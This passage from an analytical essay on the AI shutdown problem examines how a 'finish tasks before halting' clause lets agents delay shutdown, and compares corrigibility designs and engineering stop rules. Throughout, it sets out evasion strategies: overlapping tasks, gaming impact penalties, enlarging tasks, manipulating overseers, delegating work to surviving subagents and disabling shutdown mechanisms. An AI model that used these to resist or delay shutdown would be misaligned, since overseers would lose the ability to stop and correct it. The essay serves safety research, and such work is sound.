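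Thornley's remedy for recklessness is to shut the agent down and retrain it, for example so that it also cares about avoiding illegal acts. He considers this an advantage of the proposal, because the lack of preference about length is the only thing developers need to get right the first time, and they can correct other faults later. But they can retrain the agent only if it halts, and under a loose clause, a neutral agent that does better work when its tasks overlap may not halt.

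## Agents that want to stop, defer to people or stay ready to stop

A neutral agent won't give anything up to keep running, but it also has no reason to stop. Four other designs are meant to change this. One makes the agent want to be shut down, another has it treat a request to shut down as evidence about what people want, a third keeps it in a condition where stopping is safe, and the fourth takes away points if it makes itself harder to stop.

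### Wanting to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. If the agent could reach its own off switch, it would shut itself down without doing any work, so the designers put obstacles in its way, such as locking the shutdown button in a safe, and remove them once it has done enough work. If the agent learns to crack the lock first, it uses this dangerous ability to shut itself down rather than to harm people.

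This goal reverses the incentive to overlap tasks. Suppose the archive agent loses 1 point for every hour it runs. It receives a shutdown request at hour 5, and its current copying job ends at hour 10. If it started a second ten-hour job at hour 8, it would halt at hour 18 instead of hour 10 and lose another 8 points, so it doesn't start another job before the first one ends. Unlike a utility-indifferent agent, it also has a reason to avoid long jobs in case a request comes.

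An agent that wants to be shut down might still overlap tasks for a while. If people promise to shut it down after it copies a hundred archives, and it can copy them faster two at a time, it will. But the agent wants to reach the end of the list. Goldstein and Robinson add that an agent with this goal can't keep checking whether it has succeeded, as an agent that makes paperclips might, because it is off once it succeeds.

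The agent may instead finish too quickly. Suppose it needs another five hours to make a careful copy but can finish in three by skipping the final checks. An inspector catches a bad copy with probability d and makes the agent redo it, which takes ten hours. Rushing then takes 3 + 10d hours on average, so the agent works carefully only if d is above 20%. If nobody inspects the copy, the agent can call it complete at once and halt.

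An agent could also empty its task list by giving its tasks to other agents that keep running after it halts. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an agent that builds another agent has the same worries about unsafe goals as a human designer, so it has a reason to make its subagents seek shutdown too. This reply is weaker for an agent that wants to shut down permanently, because it has little reason to worry about a subagent misbehaving later unless the subagent might switch it back on.

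In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers an agent whose main goal is to shut down and whose secondary goal is to do useful work. He warns that if training also taught the agent to "always complete all objectives given", it might postpone shutdown until it had done the secondary work as well as possible, even if its main goal was to shut down quickly and gracefully. His design also includes a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button, but if the agent had to finish its tasks before halting, pressing the button wouldn't stop it until it had no open tasks.

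Soares and colleagues raise the best-known objection, warning that an agent that wants to be shut down would manipulate people into doing it. For example, an agent that should be making cute pictures of animals might make disturbing ones until somebody turned it off. Goldstein and Robinson answer that this is a safe way to fail, because the agent then shuts down and its designers can try again. They also suggest responding to misbehavior with a "slow shutdown", which would reduce the agent's computing power until it could barely act without being fully off, so that misbehaving would be a worse way to reach its goal than doing the work.

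The reply is convincing for an agent that makes pictures, but an agent that runs cranes could hurt someone while trying to alarm its owners. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process, and then deploying agents with other goals. That avoids the manipulation, but the deployed agents would have no reason to empty their task lists.

### Treating a request as evidence

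Thorstad argued that a request to shut down can change what an agent believes about its work. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model this idea mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot tries to maximise what a person values but is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off. The action is worth U to the person, and U may be negative.

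| Robot's choice | Person would allow the action | Person would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Shut itself down | 0 | 0 |

If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the robot's incentive to wait is

E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the expected value of the robot's best choice without asking the person. If the person allows every good action and stops every bad one, waiting removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, so the robot never gains by acting without asking. It does strictly better by waiting if it thinks the action might be either good or bad.

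If an agent is allowed to finish its tasks before halting, people can stop it when it leaves a gap between tasks. Leaving a gap is therefore like waiting for their decision, while overlapping tasks is like acting without asking them.

Suppose the archive agent has been asked to halt. It can do so, which is worth 0 points, or keep copying indefinitely by overlapping its tasks. Before the request, it estimated a 95% chance that continuing would be worth 10 points to its owners and a 5% chance that it would be worth −20. It also believes that people ask for a halt in 90% of harmful cases and, by mistake, in 20% of harmless ones.

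Of 1,000 such situations, 50 would be harmful, and 45 of those would lead to a request. Of the 950 harmless ones, 190 would also lead to a request. The request therefore raises the chance of harm from 5% to 45/235, or about 19%. After taking the request into account, the agent concludes that the people who made it are probably wrong. Continuing is still worth about 0.81 × 10 − 0.19 × 20 = 4.3 points, so the agent keeps overlapping its tasks.

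The table shows the value of continuing after a request to stop if people make fewer mistakes, and if the agent starts out more confident.

| Harmless cases in which people ask for a halt | Agent that saw a 5% chance of harm | Agent that saw a 0.5% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| 5% | **−4.6** | 7.5 |
| 1% | **−14.8** | 0.7 |
| None | **−20** | **−20** |

The agent halts if it expects continuing to do more harm than good. If it knows that people ask it to halt only when continuing would do harm, it halts when asked, however small it thought the risk was. But if people also ask it to halt in even 1% of harmless cases, the agent that was more confident that continuing was safe keeps going.

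A second request could change the result if it came from someone who had judged the situation independently and was just as reliable. Continuing would then be worth −5.5 points to the less confident agent, even if people mistakenly asked it to stop in 20% of harmless cases. But if the same person repeated the request, the agent would learn little from it and could start another copy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes overrule people. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't have an off switch the child can use. They also prove that a robot that is certain what an action is worth has no reason to wait for a person's decision if the person might choose wrongly.

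A well-informed person and an agent may also each know things the other doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that this can make waiting for the person's decision a poor choice for the agent, even when the person is perfectly rational. In their example, an agent has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows which of two equally likely operating systems is running, and only the agent knows whether the code is in the old or new style.

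| Operating system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the person's best choice is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives them an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 point. They get 1.75 points if the agent runs old-style code without asking and waits only when the code is new.

Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always wait without loss if the person's information includes everything relevant that the agent observes. For the clause, this suggests that the agent should show the overseer its full list of tasks, with the time and risk of each, before the overseer decides. A partial report may not help, because Garber and colleagues also found cases in which limited communication, or better information for the person, made the agent defer less.

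A more basic objection is that the agent may have other ways to learn what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable its off switch, gather the information, and decide for itself whether to act. *The Veto Variable* likewise concludes that deference depends on the agent's sources of information and the accuracy of its beliefs. A loose clause makes this easier, because the agent can keep a task open while it investigates. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might doubt that it will learn people's actual preferences.

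The designers' best option is to make the agent's uncertainty match the evidence, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the person isn't fully rational, a robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone. Uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will. These models cover a single decision, but an agent that overlaps its tasks faces that decision again at every possible gap between them, and may have learned more each time.

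### Staying safe to stop

Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot trained to keep people talking. If asked to shut down, the chatbot might open a new chat window and continue the conversation, much as an agent under a loose clause might start another task. Their proposal, *shutdown instructability*, has three parts. In their notation, H = 0 means a person requests shutdown, S = 0 means the agent and all its subagents have shut down, and U is the value of the outcome to the person.

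- **Obedience:** the agent is certain to shut down if someone asks it to, or P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that this must hold even in situations where nobody would actually have asked.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect a worse outcome from letting the agent continue. The agent has to act in a way that ensures this.
- **Caution:** if the agent shuts down, the expected outcome is no worse than a neutral level, or E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0.

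Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with all three properties gives the person an expected outcome no worse than neutral. Caution is needed because an agent with only the other two can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for example by always keeping a beam in the air. A vigilant overseer would rather let the agent work another hour than have the beam fall, so they won't ask it to halt at once, and it keeps running without disobeying anyone.

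If halting an agent never does harm, its designer can drop the clause that lets it finish its tasks first. The archive agent nearly meets this condition if it keeps every original until it has verified the copy. Somebody could stop it with forty copies unfinished and lose only some computing time. Overlapping tasks then don't delay the halt, because the agent doesn't have to wait for them to end.

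The formal definition of caution isn't quite strong enough to make removing the grace period safe, because it concerns an average. Suppose a halt between crane lifts would leave people 20 points above the neutral level, because of the work already done, and a halt during a lift would leave them 100 points below it. If the crane is lifting 10% of the time, the average is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 points, so the agent counts as cautious even though one halt in ten would drop a beam. The designer has to require that halting be harmless in every state the agent enters, perhaps with an automatic brake that holds the beam and a barrier that keeps people from walking under it.

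Some systems can't meet this requirement. Carey and Everitt mention an AI that runs an electricity network, which could be dangerous to simply switch off. They say shutdown should ideally include handing control back to people responsibly. This takes time, but the agent can hand over its work without finishing it, and the designer can limit how long the handover takes.

S also has to record whether the agent shut down by a definite time. Otherwise, an agent that forever started new tasks before finishing old ones would never clearly disobey.

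Carey and Everitt show that an agent would be shutdown instructable if it maximised its ordinary reward while choosing only from plans that satisfy all three conditions. These conditions, unlike compensation for halting, are strict limits, so no amount of extra work would justify ignoring a request.

The main objection is that the designer has to know what people value to judge whether stopping the agent would harm them or whether they should ask it to stop. A designer who knew this fully could just build an agent to pursue what people value. Carey and Everitt accept this objection but suggest partial methods. Other AI systems could debate a plan, the agent could explain its consequences, and penalties could discourage large or irreversible effects. The two expect some of these methods to fall short, because the definition requires vigilance with certainty.

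The objection is less serious for a single open task, since nobody needs a complete theory of human values to know that a falling beam is bad, but it is harder to answer when people depend on the agent as a whole. Conitzer raises a similar worry about shutdown-seeking agents. An agent might help people for years before it finds a way to shut down, and by then they may be unable to manage without it. A hospital that relied on the archive agent every day could suffer if the agent halted, even if every individual copy were safe to abandon.

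### Penalising the ability to keep running

One of the penalties that Carey and Everitt suggest is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*. They wanted an agent with a mistaken goal to do little lasting damage before its designers corrected it. The agent therefore loses points for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The penalty for action a in state s is

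Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the total discounted reward the agent could expect under another goal, i. The agent's score is its ordinary reward minus a multiple of this penalty, scaled to suit its situation. The other goals don't have to resemble what people want. In the researchers' tests, randomly generated goals worked, and five could be enough.

The vertical bars mean that gains in ability add to the penalty, as losses do. If doing nothing would lead to an agent's shutdown, avoiding the shutdown makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would miss this gain.

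Turner and colleagues point out that comparing only one step ahead gives too small a penalty for delayed effects. In their example, an agent shuts down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose the only other goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step. They value disabling the switch immediately at 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. They value doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step at γ/(1 − γ), which is only 1 point less. Compared with actually shutting down, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their tests.

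The same problem arises when a task started now blocks a halt later. Suppose the archive agent has received a request, its current copy ends at hour 10, and it makes decisions once an hour. "Doing nothing" means letting the current copy run for the next hour without starting another. If staying on is worth 1 point per hour, the one-step comparison gives these values:

| When the agent starts the next copy | Value of starting it | Value of doing nothing for an hour | Penalty |
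|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 8 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Hour 9 | 250 | 1 | 249 |

At hour 9, the agent will halt if it does nothing, so starting another copy brings a large penalty. At hour 8, it could do nothing for an hour and still start the copy in time, so starting it then brings no penalty. The agent can therefore keep running forever without this penalty by always starting the next copy an hour earlier than it needs to.

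Turner and colleagues solve the problem of delayed effects by having the agent look further ahead. The agent predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. If it starts a copy at hour 8, it will still be running at hour 12, when it would otherwise have halted, so the penalty for starting the copy is large.

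They tested this on a small grid where the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off switch. Agents that looked as far as nine steps ahead left the switch alone, but those that looked only one step ahead disabled it unless the penalty had a very high weight. Agents penalised only for losing ability also disabled it.

When tasks overlap, the agent has to forecast beyond the end of every task already open. If one copy has ninety hours left, a ten-hour forecast shows the agent running whether or not it starts another copy, so the penalty again leaves out the delay.

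The common worry that penalties of this kind make agents too passive to be useful matters less here before a request, because doing nothing wouldn't lead to a halt and the agent can overlap tasks without gaining any ability to avoid one. Defining "doing nothing" is a more serious problem. A copy continues by itself, but a crane agent has to act to lower a beam. If it does nothing after a request, the beam stays up, the task stays open and the agent keeps running. Lowering the beam leads to a halt, which ends the agent's ability to pursue any goal, so the penalty discourages it from finishing.

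The designer could instead compare each action with continuing the open tasks and starting no others. This would remove the crane's reason not to finish, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a new task. Turner and colleagues found that the choice of comparison matters a lot. In one test, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to be broken, because it was penalized for differences from a world in which it had never acted.

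### When the last task stalls

The four designs differ most clearly when a task won't end by itself. Suppose somebody has asked the archive agent to halt, and its last copy stalls at 99%. The agent can safely cancel the copy, but the clause lets the agent keep running until it does.

| Design | What it does about the stalled copy | Does it have a reason to bring its open tasks to zero? |
|---|---|---|
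| Shutdown-seeking agent | Cancels it, or calls it complete | Yes, whether or not anyone has asked it to halt |
| Agent in the off-switch game | Cancels it if the request convinces it that running on would do harm | Only if it is convinced; otherwise it may prefer to keep a task open |
| Shutdown-instructable agent | Halts with the copy unfinished | No, but it doesn't need to, because it can halt safely with tasks open |
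| Agent with the attainable-utility penalty | May leave it stalled | No, only a reason not to start tasks that would delay the halt |

The penalty can even discourage the agent from cancelling the copy. If the agent continues its open task and starts no others, it waits forever, so cancelling would count as a large loss of ability. The shutdown-seeking agent has the strongest reason to clear its list, but it has that reason whether or not anyone has asked it to shut down, so it may also try to provoke a shutdown request while people still need it to work.

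## Rewriting the clause

All of these designs depend on giving the agent the right goals. A designer who doubts this will work can instead tighten the finish-before-halting clause. The clause could freeze the task list when shutdown is requested, or set a deadline followed by a forced stop. It could also let someone other than the agent judge when a task is complete, or require plans that the agent can abort or save at any point. Server and machinery engineers already use several of these rules.

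### Freezing the list and refusing new work

A frozen list and a ban on new tasks stop the agent from overlapping tasks after a shutdown request, and if no task can exceed a fixed length, the agent will halt within that time. But it still has an incentive to have a long task open before the request. Suppose the archive agent can run a 1,000-hour check of everything in the data centre. If it starts a new check every 100 hours, at least one check will always have 900 hours or more left when a shutdown request arrives. That check is genuine and began before the request, so it belongs on the list.

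A ten-hour limit on each task would prevent this only if the agent were forced to stop when the time ran out, even with the task unfinished. The limit would then be a deadline.

An agent can also enlarge a task that is already on the list. If the entry reads "copy the customer archives", the agent can keep adding archives to the job after the shutdown request. An entry such as "copy archives 14 to 20 by hour 18" makes this harder.

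The ban on new work is harder to apply when the agent has to start a new task to finish an old one. An agent operating a crane may have to move a truck before it can lower a beam. If the ban covers moving the truck, the beam stays in the air, but if the agent may start anything it considers necessary, the ban does little to restrict it. One compromise is to treat the extra step as part of the old task and count it towards the same time limit.

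Web servers often shut down by refusing new requests and finishing old ones, which engineers call draining. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, groups the programs into units called pods. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, a pod becomes "unready" when someone deletes it and stays unready while its programs stop, which helps keep new requests away from it. DevOpsCube's *Kubernetes Graceful Shutdown with SIGTERM & preStop Hooks* says the program itself should stop accepting requests, finish those in progress and close its database connections.

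Unlike a server, which mostly receives its work from outside, an agent can create its own tasks, so cutting off incoming requests would not stop the archive agent from choosing another archive. The ban therefore has to apply to the agent's tools, as it does in the harness that starts no further commands after a stop.

Someone may still want the refused work done. Kubernetes can replace a pod with a nearly identical one, which is convenient during maintenance. But if people are shutting down an agent because it behaves badly, a nearly identical replacement probably will too.

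### Setting a deadline

Draining can take a long time if an old request is slow, so Kubernetes limits how long it can take. Raveendran (2024) explains that Kubernetes first sends each program a SIGTERM signal, which tells it to stop. The program then has a grace period, 30 seconds by default, to shut down properly. If it is still running after that, Kubernetes ends it by force with a second signal, SIGKILL.

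The operator can choose a longer period, but the program can't extend it by being busy. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices* explains that the period keeps running during any clean-up routine the operator has set up, and that Kubernetes does not wait for the routine to finish.

A deadline limits the delay however the agent arranges its tasks, but it brings back the harm of stopping tasks midway. If the archive agent makes one ten-hour copy at a time and a request comes at a random moment, a two-hour deadline interrupts the copy 80% of the time, and an eight-hour deadline 20% of the time. If the agent starts a new copy every hour, ten are in progress at any moment, and a two-hour deadline interrupts eight of them.

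Thirty seconds is enough for many pods partly because the software around them already has to handle a pod disappearing without warning, which can happen when its computer fails. An agent that runs a crane has no such protection unless its designers build it.

Machine builders must decide whether to cut the power immediately or bring the machine to rest first. The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which JVL's motor manual *Mac050* summarises from the European edition. The last column of the table draws on wenglor's *Stop Category*.

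| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power to the moving parts afterwards | Suitable in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to rest while the power is on | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to rest while the power is on | On | No |

JVL adds that whether an emergency stop should be category 0 or 1 depends on a risk assessment, and that the stop must override all other functions in every mode. Cutting the power at once isn't always safer, because the machine may coast before it stops. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to keep out of the area while a machine is coasting.

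Category 1 is the closest to a finish-before-halting clause, since it also allows some activity after the stop request. But the power stays on only to stop the machine safely, not to let a lathe finish the part it is cutting.

A clause modelled on category 1 would still need a time limit. In JVL's summary, the power goes off once the stop is achieved. If an agent similarly lost power only after reaching a safe state, an agent that never reached one would never lose power. The designer can avoid this by starting a timer at the shutdown request and cutting the power when the timer expires.

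A deadline may also give the agent a reason to start work that is dangerous to interrupt, if the overseer can grant extensions. Suppose the owners lose 5 points for each extra hour and would lose 100 for a dropped beam. An overseer who finds a beam in the air at the deadline will allow another hour. If the agent can lift a new beam before that hour is up, the overseer will face the same choice again, and after twenty extensions the owners will have lost as much as they would have from one dropped beam. A ban on new lifts solves this, because the overseer then has to wait only for the last beam to come down.

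Restarting the clock whenever the agent makes progress also weakens a deadline. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, allows something similar. Software that sends a request should set a time limit for the reply, and it may restart the clock each time it receives a progress report. But MCP also recommends a maximum that applies regardless of progress, to limit the effects of misbehaving software. An agent that overlaps its tasks always has progress to report, so without a maximum it could run forever. MCP's maximum limits only how long the sender waits. When that time runs out, the sender cancels the request, but the receiver may keep working.

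OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires a time limit on autonomous work. A model and its user must share an understanding of what the model may do, called a scope, and "every scope must include a shutdown timer". When the timer runs out, the model must take no further action until someone confirms a new scope. The rule makes no exception for unfinished tasks.

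The timer starts when the job starts, not when a user asks the model to stop. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model asks to book a business trip and complete all the reservations within 24 hours. With a 24-hour timer, if five hours had passed when the user asked it to stop, the user would wait at most 19 more, even if the model treated the request as permission to finish its bookings. OpenAI also wants any sub-agents the model uses to respect stop-work requests.

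How well this works depends on enforcement. OpenAI recommends recording the latest permitted time in a standard format so that the platform can check and enforce it, but acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document, which it updates continuously. People can also keep renewing the timer. OpenAI warns that users asked to confirm trivial actions could start approving everything automatically, and they might do the same with an agent that asked for another hour every hour.

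### Letting someone else judge completion

An outside judge can prevent the agent from stretching a task or calling a bad copy finished, but only if the judge has evidence that doesn't come from the agent. A judge who sees only a progress figure can't tell whether a copy at 99% has stalled.

For archives, the judge can compare checksums, which are short codes calculated from the contents of a file. If the codes for the original and the copy differ, the copy is faulty. Other tasks have no such test. For example, an agent investigating suspected fraud may be the only one that knows which leads are left, so the judge has to rely on its account.

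Reviewing finished copies also takes time. If a person does this once a day, a copy that ends just after a review could keep the agent running for nearly another 24 hours, so any deadline should include the time needed for the review.

In the Model Context Protocol, a task's recorded status can be misleading. An agent's application can ask a server to carry out a long job, and the server reports whether the job is still in progress. Under the protocol's *Tasks* (2025), an experimental version, a server that receives a valid cancellation should try to stop the work. But it must mark the task as cancelled before it replies, and the task keeps that status even if the work continues to the end. A shutdown program that counted only tasks marked as in progress could therefore find none while several were still running.

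The Agentic AI Foundation reports that the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol moved tasks into a separate extension. Cancellation in the *Tasks Extension* is "cooperative", which means the server must acknowledge a request to cancel but decides whether and when to act on it. The task may still appear as in progress afterwards, or may finish normally.

The application can also delete its records of a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. An agent could therefore cancel all its delegated jobs and halt, leaving some of them running with nobody tracking them. The extension also lacks the experimental version's command for listing open tasks. Its designers dropped the command because servers can't always identify which tasks belong to which application, and a list might expose one customer's tasks to another.

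A frozen list therefore has to come from records that someone keeps as the tasks begin. The separate shutdown controller proposed in *Safe AI Evaluation* could keep these records and follow each task after the agent halts. It should also check directly whether the work has stopped, for example by seeing whether an archive is still growing. If the work is still going, the controller should withdraw the access that the work needs.

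### Plans that can stop at any point

If the agent can stop safely at any moment, it hardly matters whether its tasks overlap. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes how an agent could arrange its work to make stopping safe. He defines an *abortable* plan as one that can easily be switched to having very low net impact on the world.

In his example, someone tells an AI to paint a car pink, and it starts by building tiny self-copying machines to do the painting. Pressing a shutdown button stops the AI, but the machines it has already built may carry on. An AI with an abort button would have designed the machines so that an abort instruction at any time would make all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves with as little further action by the AI as possible. The combined effect of the unfinished plan and the abort should be minimal.

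Saving a task, unlike aborting it, lets an agent resume it later. The archive agent can save a record of what it has copied so that it or another agent can continue from that point. Saving the painting job's state would not remove the tiny machines, so they would also need a reliable way to stay inactive.

Both precautions take effort. The AI in Yudkowsky's example has to give every machine a self-destruct mechanism, make sure each copy inherits it, and provide a signal that reaches them all. Suppose the archive agent takes three minutes for each save, loses everything since the last save if it is halted suddenly, and is halted this way once every 1,000 hours on average. The table shows the share of working time it loses.

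| Time between saves | Lost to saving | Lost to halts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | 0.05% | 5.05% |
| 10 hours | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 hours | 0.05% | 5% | 5.05% |

An agent that wants to copy as much as possible saves every ten hours. Owners who want to lose no more than an hour's work in any halt have to give up about another 4% of the agent's time. A utility-indifferent agent acts as if no shutdown request will come, so it would not make even the ten-hour saves for the sake of a shutdown. The clause therefore has to make saving a condition for starting a task.

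The designer also has to decide how much time and effort the agent should spend preserving its ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues raise this question but do not answer it. A fixed allowance, such as 5% of working time, would at least keep the agent from spending all its time on precautions.

Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email that people have already read. When an irreversible step is necessary, OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the model to prepare for a sudden shutdown, for example by backing up its data, doing a trial run, or recording what it has done and how to repair the effects. The model should also favour steps that are easy to reverse. In one example, a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead. If somebody stopped that job halfway, the user would still have every email.

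Aborting a plan can itself take a long time, for example if it means taking down a half-finished building, so a clause that requires abortable plans should also limit how long an abort may take.

### One request under a combined rule

The five repairs work better together. A possible rule for the archive agent, with invented time limits, is:

1. Before any request, the agent may start only tasks that it can safely save or abort within an hour.
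2. When a request arrives, a controller outside the agent starts a clock, freezes the list of tasks and blocks new ones.
3. The agent may finish a listed task if it can do so within four hours. It must save or abort the others immediately.
4. The controller decides whether each copy is complete by comparing checksums.
5. After four hours, the agent must save or abort everything that is left. After five, the controller cuts the power and withdraws the agent's access to outside tools, whatever is still open.

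Suppose the agent follows the overlapping schedule from earlier, in which a new ten-hour copy starts every eight hours, and is also running the 1,000-hour check. A request arrives at hour 9.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 | The controller lists Task 1, with one hour left, Task 2, with nine hours left, and the long check. It blocks Task 3, due to start at hour 16. |
| 9.25 | The agent has saved Task 2 and the check, because neither could finish by hour 13. |
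| 10 | Task 1 ends. |
| 10.5 | The controller confirms that the copy is sound, and the agent halts. |

The delay is an hour and a half. If the checksums didn't match, the agent could spend until hour 13 repairing the copy. It would then have to save or abort the job, and the controller would cut the power at hour 14 if the agent was still running. **The longest possible delay is five hours**, regardless of how many tasks the agent had open, how long they were or what it reported about them. This assumes that the controller works, that the agent has no copy of itself elsewhere, and that the clock starts when the person makes the request. Jobs on other people's servers could run longer if those servers ignored the cancellation.

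A shutdown-averse agent now has much less to gain by preparing for a request. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of a request, overlap was worth up to 10 points. If the agent earns a point an hour and can now gain at most five hours, preparation is worth no more than 0.25 points.

The rule also excludes some useful work. A concrete pour that takes twelve hours and would be ruined by a break doesn't qualify unless another operator can take over within an hour. The owners could make an exception, but they would then have to accept a delay of at least twelve hours if a shutdown request came at the start of the pour.

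Tightening the clause may also make tampering more attractive. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.99, disabling the shutdown mechanism would be worth 60 points after a 40-point penalty. Under the loose clause, the agent can earn 90 points by overlapping its tasks, so it leaves the mechanism alone. If the tighter clause stops it from gaining time by overlapping, its only other option is to halt when asked, which earns about 51 points, so it disables the mechanism. The designer therefore has to increase the penalty to at least 49 points or put the controller out of the agent's reach.
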